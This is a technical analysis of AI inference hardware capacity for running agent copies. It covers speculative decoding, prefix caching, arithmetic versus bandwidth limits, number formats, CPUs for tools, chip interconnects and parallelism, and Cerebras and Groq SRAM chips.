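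In speculative decoding, a draft model guesses γ tokens and the server accepts each guess with probability α. Erdil's formula for the average number of tokens per pass is (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α), which is about 3.0 for four guesses at 80% acceptance. In Erdil's tests on pairs of Llama models, acceptance ranged from 70% to 90%. Epoch AI likewise estimates that the best implementations triple decode throughput at a fixed batch size. The gain in total throughput is smaller, at 1.6 to 2 times, because speculative decoding does not speed up prefill.

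Agents may not get the full threefold gain. Checking guesses takes arithmetic capacity away from other work unless the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, and every rejected guess wastes some of that capacity. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several drafting methods in vLLM on H100s. One method sped up an 8-billion-weight Llama model solving school mathematics problems by a factor of 1.73 with a single session, but by only 1.21 with 128 sessions.

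Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, found a steeper decline on an agent that writes programs for coding contests. EAGLE-3, a common drafting method, made a small Qwen model over 2.5 times as fast with one session, but slower than ordinary decoding once the batch limit exceeded 32. The model rejected 53% of EAGLE-3's guesses, and 89% of guesses made by copying phrases from earlier text. Liu and colleagues found that copying worked well for code editing, however, because much of the output repeats the input. Wang and colleagues' method copies only from earlier text from the same kind of task stage, such as reasoning or tool use. This cut rejections to 26% and gave speed-ups of up to 2.02 times.

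These were small models in which every token uses all the weights, so a moderate batch was enough to occupy the arithmetic units. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) points out that mixture-of-experts models rarely become compute bound and can benefit even in large batches. Long histories should also help, since they keep decoding memory bound. A threefold gain therefore seems possible for Kimi K2.6, but it is probably at the optimistic end of the range, given the rejection rates on agent work.

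### Why specification sheets overstate speed

Epoch AI estimated how far real servers fall short of their stated speeds by fitting its formula to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5 from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX collection. K2.5 appears to have the same core architecture as K2.6. In the best fit, servers reached 65% of the stated arithmetic speed and 30% of the stated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. For 8,000-token requests, this lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. Throughput falls further for decode with long histories, because it depends on memory bandwidth.

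Epoch AI did not model the links between chips, so time spent sending data from one chip to another counts as lost bandwidth in its 30% figure. The figure therefore does not mean that HBM itself delivers under a third of its rated speed. Erdil accounts for communication separately and assumes that chips sustain 75% of their memory bandwidth.

Much of the fixed delay comes from starting and coordinating work. Erdil's figures for the H100 are about 4 microseconds to launch a piece of work on the chip and about 6.8 microseconds to start an exchange between chips. If each layer needs four of each, a 61-layer model loses 2.6 milliseconds per pass before it has moved any data. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer at 1.5 microseconds each, which would cut the delay to about 0.3 milliseconds. Uneven routing adds to the delay because the other chips have to wait for the one holding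 the busiest experts.

The table applies Epoch AI's fit to decode on a GB200 rack, with 88,000 tokens of history per copy and no speculative decoding.

| Copies writing at once | Tokens per second each, from specifications | Tokens per second each, after calibration | Whole rack, after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 710 | 103 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 280 | 59 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 160 | 39 | 39,000 |
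| 2,000 | 86 | 23 | 46,000 |
| 4,200 (memory full) | 43 | 12 | 51,000 |

Filling the rack instead of stopping at 1,000 copies raises total output by only 30% and makes each copy less than a third as fast. Cutting the batch from 1,000 to 100 makes each copy 2.7 times as fast, but each token uses 3.8 times as much rack time. Commercial "fast modes" offer a similar trade. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, cited 2.5 times the speed for 6 times the price, and Pope named batch size as the main reason.

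The advertised FLOP/s figure is an even worse guide to decode performance. With 1,000 copies running at the calibrated speed, the rack would use less than a tenth of its arithmetic capacity. In Davies and colleagues' model, small batches use 1% or less of arithmetic capacity.

At Epoch AI's minimum of 35 tokens per second, the calibrated rack can run about 1,160 copies without speculative decoding, little more than a quarter of the number that fit in memory. This result depends heavily on the efficiency figure, and Erdil's 75% for bandwidth would raise it to about 3,100 copies. Epoch AI's fit is also rough, because it uses a single value of each parameter for all types of hardware and the fastest runs of these models used systems much smaller than a full rack.

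A threefold gain from speculative decoding would bring a GB200 rack's memory capacity and bandwidth almost into balance. A full rack makes about 12 passes per second, so each of its 4,200 copies would produce about 36 tokens per second if the chips could do the arithmetic fast enough. A GB300 rack can hold the histories of about 6,500 copies, but at 35 tokens per second its bandwidth would support only about 4,350 writing at once, 4% more than the GB200 rack.

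## When arithmetic speed is the limit

The copy counts based on bandwidth cover copies that are generating text, with their earlier tokens already in the cache. The server also has to process the text each copy reads, a step called prefill, and its speed depends on FLOP/s. For requests with 8,000 input tokens, Epoch AI estimates that prefill on a GB200 rack takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per request, or about 1 second for a batch of 1,000. The memory traffic for the same batch takes only 1.4 milliseconds, because the server reads the weights once for all 8 million tokens.

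Latent attention adds arithmetic to decode as well. When servers load Kimi K2.6, they fold the step that expands its compressed vectors into keys and values into the model's weights, so they don't have to repeat that expansion for every output token. Each head then compares its query with the compressed vectors directly, using about 512 numbers per earlier token instead of 128. Epoch AI estimates that this takes three to four times the attention arithmetic of an ordinary design, but the cache to read is much smaller.

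### Where a rack runs out of arithmetic

Decode leaves arithmetic units idle and prefill leaves memory links idle, so servers run the two together. In chunked prefill, the server splits new input into pieces and processes a piece alongside each decode pass. A batch then takes as long as its total arithmetic or its total data movement, whichever is longer. For B sessions that each read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000, Epoch AI gets:

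t_batch = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

Reading the weights 1,000 times takes 869 milliseconds, and all the sessions share those reads. Up to about 870 sessions, data movement takes longer than arithmetic, so each extra session raises the rack's output. Beyond that, arithmetic takes longer, and extra sessions only slow the others down. With 25,000-token inputs, the crossover falls to about 130 sessions because attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the input length.

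Both crossovers are approximate. Epoch AI's calculation gives decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per session in one line and 0.5 in a later one. Using 0.3 would put the first crossover at about 1,090. For 25,000-token inputs, Kimi K2.6's dimensions suggest a crossover nearer 250 if the server compares each token only with earlier ones.

These figures also assume that chips reach their specified speeds. Real servers fall further short on bandwidth than on arithmetic. For 8,000-token inputs, using Epoch AI's measured efficiencies raises the point at which arithmetic becomes the limit to several thousand sessions. That is still well below the 11,400 copies a rack can run at 35 tokens per second, so arithmetic sets the count for short requests.

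Overlapping prefill and decode is not easy in practice. In runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Quilici and colleagues saw some chips repeatedly start prefill while sessions on neighbouring chips waited to continue generating text. Forcing rounds of decode between the prefills raised output by 141% but lengthened the median wait for a first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

Supply trends are another reason to count FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that total memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold per year and total arithmetic speed 3.4-fold, so arithmetic should become the tighter limit in the long run. On individual chips, arithmetic speed used to grow faster than memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years.

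### One agent turn, with and without the cache

Epoch AI's crossovers assume no prefix caching. One turn of Kimi K2.6 with 128,000 tokens of history and 1,000 tokens of output illustrates how much difference caching makes.

Each token needs about 64 billion operations on the weights, which a GB200 rack does at its 4-bit speed of 720 PFLOP/s. Comparing a token with one earlier token takes about 2.5 million operations in prefill and 8.5 million in decode, over all heads and layers. The rack does these at its 8-bit speed of 360 PFLOP/s. For n new tokens at the end of a history of L tokens:

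t_prefill = n × 64 billion ÷ 720 PFLOP/s + n × (L − n/2) × 2.5 million ÷ 360 PFLOP/s

Each new token has to search an average of L − n/2 earlier tokens. The value of n is 128,000 with nothing cached and 6,400 with 95% cached. The table gives the rack time for one turn, assuming that 1,000 sessions share each read of the weights.

| Work | Nothing cached | 95% cached |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill arithmetic | 68 ms | 6.1 ms |
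| Decode arithmetic | 3.1 ms | 3.1 ms |
| **Total arithmetic** | **71 ms** | **9.2 ms** |
| **Decode memory traffic** | **8.7 ms** | **8.7 ms** |
| Total arithmetic, calibrated | 110 ms | 14 ms |
| Decode memory traffic, calibrated | 29 ms | 29 ms |

Without the cache, arithmetic is the limit by a wide margin. With 95% cached, arithmetic and memory traffic take almost the same time at specified speeds, but after calibration memory traffic takes twice as long. Speculative decoding could make arithmetic the limit again, since an average of about two tokens per pass would cut the time for memory traffic to roughly that for arithmetic.

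With no input cached, the calibrated estimate is that arithmetic speed limits a rack to about 260 copies, each running at 35 tokens per second. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 300 per rack for 128,000-token requests. With 95% of the input cached, memory bandwidth becomes the limit, at roughly 800 copies without speculative decoding. A forecast that uses Epoch AI's long-context figure as the capacity for agents therefore probably understates the number of copies by a factor of about three.

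### Whether the hit rate decides

For this turn, arithmetic and memory traffic balance when the cache supplies about 95.5% of the input at specified speeds, or about 87% after calibration. The balance also depends on the amount of output, so the number of new input tokens per output token is a better guide than the cache hit rate. The balance point is about 6 new input tokens per output token at specified speeds and about 17 after calibration. Once the history is long, its length barely changes this point, because a longer history increases the work of reading input and writing output in the same proportion.

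SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* reports that the median request in the AgentX dataset has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The table compares that request, at two hit rates, with the specimen step and the worked turn.

| Case | New input per output token | Limit at specified speeds | Limit after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen step, 875 new tokens and 214 output | 4 | Bandwidth | Bandwidth |
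| Worked turn, 95% cached | 6.4 | Arithmetic, narrowly | Bandwidth |
| AgentX median, 97.5% cached | 8 | Arithmetic | Bandwidth |
| AgentX median, 92% cached | 26 | Arithmetic | Arithmetic |
| Worked turn, nothing cached | 128 | Arithmetic | Arithmetic |

The B300 server in the AgentX runs had a hit rate of 92%, and *TraceLab* reports 97.5% after tool results. Arithmetic speed can therefore be the limit for some real agents and not for others. A forecaster needs the average hit rate as well as the typical one, because a few complete misses can double the total prefill arithmetic. Recomputing the specimen step's whole history would take as much prefill arithmetic as about 75 ordinary steps.

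Software changes alone can also raise the hit rate. Quilici and colleagues describe a fault in ATOM, AMD's serving program. The program found most reusable histories but then discarded them because a small piece of each was missing. Fixing the fault raised the hit rate on one set of agent sessions from 5.6% to 96.45%. For the turn in the worked example, that change would cut the time spent on prefill arithmetic from 67 milliseconds to about 4.

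Zhao and Liu argue that memory capacity and bandwidth are now the two critical bottlenecks for long contexts. Their decode example is a Llama model that uses all its weights for every token and whose attention does much less arithmetic per byte than Kimi K2.6's. They recommend running prefill and decode on separate chips because the stages need such different hardware. An operator who does this needs enough FLOP/s in the prefill group and enough bandwidth in the decode group, and cannot use one group's spare capacity for the other.

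The proportions in actual deployments suggest that prefill remains expensive even with caching. Two of the competitive AgentX configurations for V4 Pro appear to use 16 chips for prefill and 12 for decode on the GB200, and 24 and 16 on the GB300. (This assumes that the labels follow the usual order, with prefill first.)

### Number formats

A chip's FLOP/s also depends on how many bits each number has. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so a chip can hold more of them, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. The gain can be larger when a chip has circuits dedicated to one format. Epoch AI estimated, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on such circuits ran about 10 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic.

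According to NVIDIA's specifications, a GB200 chip does about 2.5 PFLOP/s at 16 bit, 5 at 8 bit and 10 at 4 bit. An H100 does about 1 at 16 bit and 2 at 8 bit, and has no faster 4-bit mode. It can store weights at 4 bits, but has to convert them to a longer format before multiplying. A GB200 chip is therefore about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bit, and about 5 times as fast if each chip uses its fastest format.

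This can reverse the ranking of two stocks. In the table, an EFLOP/s is 1,000 PFLOP/s.

| | 300,000 H100s | 100,000 GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 300 EFLOP/s | 250 EFLOP/s |
| Fastest format on each chip | 590 EFLOP/s | 1,000 EFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,000 PB/s | 800 PB/s |

The H100 owner has more total arithmetic speed at 16 bit, but the GB200 owner has more at 4 bit. In this example, the 16-bit ranking happens to be the better guide to which stock can run more bandwidth-limited agents.

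The 4-bit figure is also a poor measure of the arithmetic that long-running agents need. In Epoch AI's set-up, only the work on the weights uses 4-bit numbers, while attention uses 8-bit ones. The work on the weights is about 7% of the arithmetic in the cached turn. The GB300 rack does arithmetic faster than the GB200 only at 4 bits, so it would save about 2% of the arithmetic time on that turn, compared with about a fifth on a request with 8,000 tokens of new input.

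Peak speeds in the same format can also mislead if the software is not ready. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) describes AMD's MI355X as highly competitive on paper. At 8 bit, with prefill and decode on separate chips, it slightly outperformed Nvidia's B200 at some speeds. When operators added 4-bit arithmetic and spread the model's experts over many chips, the B200 clearly outperformed it. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* compares chips only within a single format, and its best 4-bit result for the MI355X on the model Qwen3.5 is 58% below the B200's.

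### Processors that run the tools

Agents also need CPUs, the ordinary processors that run their commands and tests. At the *TraceLab* ratio of tool time to model time, about 1,500 copies are waiting for tools for every 1,000 that are using the model. A GB200 rack contains 36 CPUs with 72 cores each, or 2,592 cores. That is enough for 1,500 tools that each keep one core busy, but 1,500 test suites running on eight cores each would need 12,000. Many tools use far less because they mostly wait for a website or a file. Tools that train models also need AI chips, so they compete with the copies for them.

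Much of the public argument that CPUs are becoming a bottleneck comes from companies that sell them:

- AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, argued at a conference that agents rely more heavily on CPUs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AMD's CTO on why agentic AI needs more CPUs*.
- Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave promote Nvidia's Vera CPUs for sandboxes, the isolated environments where agents run commands, according to Gayton (2026), in *Nvidia and CoreWeave rethink agentic AI infrastructure*.
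- Arm claims that its AGI CPU is 20% faster per chip than an AMD rival on seven agent workloads, and nearly twice as fast per rack. Uko (2026), in *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack*, notes that the rack figure comes from a model and that Arm developed the test method with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI.

Arm's result compares one CPU with another, so it is not evidence that CPUs limit the number of agents. *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes rising CPU sales to agents, but those sales are weak evidence of a limit because buyers may be adding enough CPUs to prevent a shortage.

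Researchers at the University of Texas and Microsoft Azure, which rents out both CPUs and AI chips, have a less direct interest. They found that multi-step workflows create bottlenecks between the two kinds of processor (Swain, 2026, *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design*). Independent testing of CPUs on agent work is at an early stage. The hardware site Tom's Hardware presented its first attempt in October (Roach, 2026, *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI*).

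The clearest measurements are of the CPU work needed to serve the model, before any tool runs. Quilici and colleagues report that one serving program spent an average of 185 milliseconds per request preparing the input, largely because it converted the entire history from text into tokens again at every turn. Converting only the changed part cut this to 11 milliseconds. In Nvidia's Dynamo software, the router that assigns requests to chips became a bottleneck as live histories grew longer and more numerous. Batching the router's cache lookups and records raised median output by 22% with 512 concurrent agents.

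An operator can usually relieve a shortage of CPUs by adding ordinary servers. Thomas (2026), in *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs*, cites analysts who expect that moving agents' tools to separate machines could keep AI chips busier, though the extra network traffic might offset some of the savings. Without more CPUs, tools take longer and each copy gets less done, while its history still takes up memory.

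## Links between chips: serving models too large for one server

A GB200 rack has 72 chips with about 186 GB of memory each, and a chip can only get data from another chip's memory over a link. Kimi K2.6 needs at least three of these chips just to hold its weights. The copy counts so far are based on treating the rack as one machine with 13.4 TB of memory.

Kimi K3 is too big even for a server with eight B200 chips, as Quilici and colleagues found. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, the model has 896 experts in each of 92 layers. At 4 bits, these take about 1.45 TB with their scaling factors. The other 55 billion or so weights add about 0.11 TB if they are at 16 bits. A B200 has 180 GB of memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so eight of them have 1.44 TB, which is too little for the weights alone. Eight B300s have about 2.3 TB, enough for the weights and perhaps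 450 agent histories of 128,000 tokens each.

### Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism

**Tensor parallelism** splits each weight matrix across the chips. The chips all work on the same token, then add up their partial results in an exchange called an all-reduce. Each chip has fewer weights to read, so the token takes less time, but the chips must stop for an exchange several times per layer.

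Latent attention is poorly suited to dividing attention heads among chips. All the heads in Kimi K2.6 search the same compressed vectors, so if eight chips split the heads, each chip needs the whole cache, and the group can hold little more history than one chip could. Operators can instead keep each session's attention on one chip and split only the experts. For very long histories, they can also use context parallelism, in which each chip stores and searches part of one history and the chips merge their results.

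**Pipeline parallelism** gives the first layers to one group of chips, the next layers to another, and so on. Very little data passes between groups, but each token still has to go through every layer, so it arrives no sooner. Keeping all the groups busy also requires splitting the batch into at least as many small batches as there are groups, and each small batch needs its own read of the weights. Erdil concluded that the only reason to use pipeline parallelism for inference is to make a model fit.

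Kimi K3 on B200s is such a case. Until recently, the serving program vLLM could not combine pipeline parallelism with speculative decoding, and Quilici and colleagues report that B200s fell well behind AMD's MI355X, which has about 50% more memory per chip. However, pipelines seem more useful for prefill than Erdil's argument suggests. When AMD's serving software used a pipeline to prefill long inputs for the model GLM-5.2, output doubled under high load and the median wait for a first token fell from 28.6 to 8.7 seconds.

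**Expert parallelism** places different experts on different chips. In each layer, a chip sends the token's vector to the chips that hold its chosen experts (dispatch), and they send their results back (combine). With more chips, each one stores and reads fewer experts and has more room for histories. But the batch has to be large enough to give all the experts work, and uneven routing still causes delays.

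| | What it divides | Data sent per token, Kimi K2.6 | Time per token | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Each weight matrix | 24 MB on 8 chips, 250 MB on 72 | Falls, then rises as chips are added | Helps even a single session |
| Pipeline | The sequence of layers | 14 KB per boundary | No shorter | At least one small batch per stage |
| Expert | The experts in each layer | About 10 MB | Falls if the load is even | Large enough to use all the experts |

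The tensor parallelism figures assume two all-reduces per layer with 16-bit numbers. They grow with the number of chips because every chip has to receive the partial results. Traffic from expert parallelism stops growing once there are more chips than experts per token, which is why Erdil thinks it needs far less communication than tensor parallelism for large groups.

### How much traffic the experts create

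The traffic for one token is:

bytes per token = width × experts per token × layers with experts × (bytes per number out + bytes per number back)

Kimi K2.6 represents each token between layers as a vector of 7,168 numbers, according to ThakiCloud's architecture analysis, *Kimi K2.6*. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes sending each number out at 1 byte and returning it at 2, for 3 bytes in total. For Kimi K2.6, that makes 7,168 × 8 × 60 × 3 bytes, or 10.3 MB per token. The paper also counts the shared expert as a destination, which would raise the total to 11.6 MB, but an operator can avoid this by putting a copy of that expert on every chip.

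Kimi K3 uses twice as many experts per token and has 50% more layers, but traffic rises only to about 15.8 MB because the model compresses each vector to 3,584 numbers for its routed experts.

Inside an NVL72 rack, each chip can send 900 GB/s over NVLink, Nvidia's link between chips. The rack's advertised 130 TB/s counts both directions. The usual data-centre connection, a 400-gigabit network card for each chip, carries 50 GB/s. At 10.3 MB of traffic per token, 72 chips could process 6.3 million tokens per second over NVLink and 350,000 over the ordinary network.

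These totals include input tokens, since the server also has to send every new input token to its experts. The table converts the totals into copies at 35 tokens per second, assuming links reach their stated speed and traffic spreads evenly.

| Work | Tokens processed per output token | Copies allowed by NVLink | Copies allowed by ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 new input tokens, 1,000 output | 9 | 19,900 | 1,100 |
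| Specimen step, 875 new and 214 output | 5.1 | 35,000 | 2,000 |
| AgentX median request, 92% cached | 27 | 6,700 | 370 |

NVLink is never the limit in these cases. For the short requests, Epoch AI's estimate works out to 11,400 copies per rack, and the ordinary network would cut that to about a tenth. In the specimen step, the long history already limits the rack to about 850 copies after calibration, and the ordinary network could carry the traffic of twice that number. With more uncached input, as in the last row, the ordinary network is the limit again, allowing 370 copies when the rack's arithmetic would allow around 620.

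DeepSeek reduces this traffic by sending a token only once to each server, which forwards it over NVLink to the right chips. It also trained DeepSeek-V3 to route each token to experts on at most four servers. If Kimi K2.6's experts were spread at random over nine servers, each token would have to reach about five other servers on average. Sending it once per server would then cut network traffic by roughly 40% and allow about 600 copies instead of 370.

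A server that moves waiting agents' histories out of HBM constantly reloads them from its ordinary memory over the PCIe connection, which the network cards also use. Zhao and colleagues warn that this reloading can saturate the connection and cause sudden delays in expert traffic.

Kimi K2.6 is small enough that an operator without a rack can put a full set of the model's weights on each eight-chip server and send nothing between servers. But nine servers then have to store and read nine sets of weights. With histories of 88,000 tokens, nine B200 servers have room for about 2,700 researcher copies, compared with 4,200 on a GB200 rack.

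With Epoch AI's measured efficiencies and a speed of 35 tokens per second, the gap widens to about 410 copies on single servers and 1,160 on the rack. That probably overstates the rack's advantage, because the bandwidth efficiency figure includes time lost to communication, and a single server should lose less. It seems reasonable to estimate that the rack runs 1.5 to 2.8 times as many copies with the same number of chips.

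### How large the fast groups are

A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by links fast enough to serve one model together. The table uses the makers' figures.

| System | Chips in the domain | Link speed per chip, each way | Fast memory in the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 450 GB/s | 0.64 TB |
| B200 server | 8 | 900 GB/s | 1.44 TB |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 900 GB/s | 13.4 TB |
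| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,800 GB/s | 20.7 TB |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | About 390 GB/s | 49 TB |
| Google Ironwood TPU pod | 9,216 | 600 GB/s | 1,770 TB |

Huawei announced a much larger successor in September 2025, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 chips.

The number of chips is a poor way to compare these systems. In Nvidia's racks, switches connect every chip to every other. In a TPU pod, each chip has direct links only to its neighbours, so a message to a distant chip passes through others and uses some of their link speed. CloudMatrix has over five times as many chips as an NVL72 rack but only about 2.3 times the total link speed. Its links are still nearly eight times as fast as a 400-gigabit network card.

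Most deployments of one model also use far fewer chips than the largest domains contain. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips with fast links, which an NVL72 rack already provides. A pod of 9,216 chips would mostly run separate instances of the model.

### Why adding chips stops making a copy faster

Erdil's model deals with a different limit, the speed of a single copy. Adding chips shortens the time spent reading weights, but every all-reduce then involves more chips and takes longer. The simplest version of the model, for short histories, is:

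time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (N × memory bandwidth per chip)

N is the number of chips, and there are four all-reduces per layer. If the chips cut each matrix along both dimensions, about √N of them take part in each all-reduce. The data travels around that group twice, at roughly 1 microsecond per hop. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on H100s, the formula gives:

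| Chips | Reading weights | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 160 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 ms | 19.6 ms | 50 |

(One H100 could not actually hold this model, so the first row is only a baseline.)

A copy runs fastest on 26 chips, and adding more does not raise its speed. The best speed rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes a copy only about 26% faster. Adding layers reduces speed especially sharply, because each layer adds its own exchanges between chips.

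Erdil derives from this the rule of thumb that the time per token grows with the square root of a model's size. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the rule predicts 135 for a model with 70 billion weights and 56 for one with 405 billion. Both predictions were consistent with the speeds of leading providers at the time.

The full model uses delays from Nvidia's communication software. It adds a fixed delay for starting each exchange and 10 microseconds for every doubling of the number of servers taking part. For DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits on H100s, it gives a maximum of 215 tokens per second on 14 chips, with speculative decoding and no other sessions in the batch.

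These delays affect fast copies much more than slow ones. If a 61-layer model ran across nine servers, communication between servers would add about 4 milliseconds to each pass, on top of 2.6 milliseconds for starting the work. A copy running at 35 tokens per second has almost 29 milliseconds per token, which is enough time for both delays. The copies in AI 2027 run at 670 tokens per second, so they would have 1.5 milliseconds per token, or 4.5 per pass if speculative decoding produced three tokens at a time. On these assumptions, they could not run across ordinary servers.

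Zhao and colleagues reach a more optimistic figure by considering only link bandwidth. They assume that each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time, and that the server splits its batch in two so that one half computes while the other communicates. On a 400-gigabit network, each exchange of vectors takes 121 microseconds. With two exchanges per layer and 61 layers, the total is 14.8 milliseconds, or 67 tokens per second. At the link speed of an NVL72 rack, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second.

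They describe the 1,200 figure as purely theoretical. It leaves out the delay in starting each exchange. DeepSeek-V3 also has 256 routed experts per layer, so a 72-chip rack could not give each expert its own chip. Erdil, by contrast, assumes that communication never overlaps with other work, but DeepSeek's production system overlaps the two.

The fixed delays are the main uncertainty. With Erdil's figures, they would total 4 milliseconds per pass through Kimi K3's 93 layers, which limits the model to about 250 passes per second on any number of chips. With the shorter delays that Davies and colleagues assume, the total would be about 0.4 milliseconds. Erdil allows that providers may have faster communication software than he modeled, so the limit could rise considerably without new hardware.

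*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control on MoE* (2026) simulated Kimi K3 with 192 combinations of server layout, parallelism, communication algorithm and network settings. The fastest combination finished in 0.23 seconds and the slowest in 3.55, which suggests that the set-up matters a lot. Communication took 89.4% of the total time on average, but that average includes many poor combinations, and a well-chosen one would presumably do much better.

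### Whether racks run more agents in practice

The cleanest comparison is between the GB200 rack and the eight-chip B200 server, because their chips are nearly the same. SemiAnalysis measured Kimi K2.5 on both, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and peak throughput rose from 4,021 tokens per second per chip on the server to 12,587 on the rack. It attributes the threefold gain to the rack's links, which let the operator spread the model's experts over as many as 16 chips for decode. That is far fewer than the rack's 72 chips, so most of the benefit may come from linking moderately more than eight. The test also used single requests, without the long cached histories of agents.

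Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro by adding agents until the system missed its targets for output speed or for the wait before the first token. Racks clearly outperformed single servers in computing efficiency and in agents per megawatt. NVIDIA supplied the configurations for both the B300 server and the GB300 rack, so uneven tuning is less of a concern than in comparisons between makers. But the power figure covers only the chips and their memory, not networking or cooling.

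NVIDIA's own comparisons are harder to interpret. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a gain of up to 15 times in throughput per megawatt from Hopper-generation chips to the GB300 rack, and attributes it to a larger domain and software. But that comparison changes the chip as well as the domain.

NVIDIA (2026) reports another large gain in provisional results for Kimi K3. At a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user, the Vera Rubin NVL72 had about 11 times the throughput per kilowatt of the GB300 NVL72. Domain size cannot explain the difference, because both racks join 72 chips. The Rubin run handled 1,024 requests at once on 32 chips, while the GB300 run handled only 48 on 48 chips. The GB300's software was probably holding it back, since one request per chip is a very light load.

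The strongest evidence against racks comes from MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion weights. In the AgentX runs, B200 and B300 servers produced more per dollar of total ownership cost than GB200 and GB300 racks. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* attributes this partly to the bottleneck in Nvidia's Dynamo router, and not to the links. Nobody had tuned the software for spreading this model over many chips, so the operator also paid more for a rack without getting the benefit.

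The model itself probably contributed. Quilici and colleagues found that the best results came from splitting M3 over two B300 chips, and a model that runs well on two chips has little need for 72. None of the best decode configurations used expert parallelism, probably because there were too few sessions to keep all the experts busy. M3 also has only four key-value heads, which limits context parallelism to two chips even in an eight-chip group.

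Some of the software problems have since proved fixable. When M3's prefill and decode chips divided its attention heads differently, the server had to break each history into thousands of small pieces to send it between them. At a concurrency of five, the slowest 1% of transfers took at least 26.7 seconds. Grouping the pieces cut this to 0.125 seconds on the same hardware.

Results for racks are mixed even on a model as large as Kimi K3. Quilici and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X beat the GB300 rack on performance per dollar for requests that took 40 to 60 seconds from start to finish. The AMD chips ran AMD's own serving program and the rack ran vLLM, so the software may explain the difference.

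## SRAM and wafer-scale chips: how fast one copy can think

Adding GPUs makes a single copy faster only until communication between them takes longer than the reading it saves. Cerebras and Groq chips shorten the reading itself by holding the model's weights in SRAM, memory built into the processor, so nothing has to come from HBM outside it. A copy can then write many times as fast as on a GPU, but SRAM has very little room for its history.

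### Memory beside the cores

Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras keeps the wafer whole and sells it as one processor, the WSE-3. Cerebras' *The Wafer-Scale Advantage* lists 44 GB of SRAM spread among 900,000 cores, with a combined bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s, as much bandwidth as 36 GB200 racks have. Groq's LPU is an ordinary-sized chip with 500 MB of SRAM. NVIDIA licensed the design and puts 256 LPUs in a rack called the Groq 3 LPX.

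| Chip | Fast memory | Memory bandwidth | Full reads per second | Link speed, each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 480,000 | 150 GB/s |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 44 GB | 43,200 TB/s | 980,000 | 300 GB/s |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 300,000 | 1,200 GB/s |
| GB200 chip | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 43 | 900 GB/s |

The Turbo is the same wafer at twice the clock speed. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* describes the CS-4 system, which is made up of three Turbos.

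A GB200 rack has to do 1,250 operations per byte read from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. *Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) puts the figure for the WSE-3 at 0.74, so even a single session can, in principle, keep the whole chip busy. Cerebras can therefore run small batches, which are fast, without leaving most of its arithmetic units idle.

The wafer's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many copies it can run. Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOP/s at 16 bit, but that assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations because they involve zeros. Without skipping, it reaches 15.6 PFLOP/s. A forecaster could therefore count one wafer as 125 H100-equivalents or as 16. Even 16 H100s have 29 times as much fast memory as the wafer. For the Turbo, The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives 250 PFLOP/s with skipping and 25 without, while SemiAnalysis'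 eight-to-one ratio would make the lower figure 31.

Fitting more SRAM on a wafer is hard because SRAM already takes up half of the WSE-3's area and newer manufacturing processes hardly shrink it. Cerebras went from 18 GB to 40 GB between its first two generations, but only to 44 GB in the third. Faster links off the wafer are also difficult because the wafer consists of 84 identical blocks. Any link circuits added at the edge would also have to appear in the middle, where they could not reach the outside.

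### How many wafers hold a model

Kimi K2.6's 500 GB of weights would fill 11.4 wafers or 1,000 LPUs, about four LPX racks. Four racks would have 12 GB left over, enough for three histories of 88,000 tokens each.

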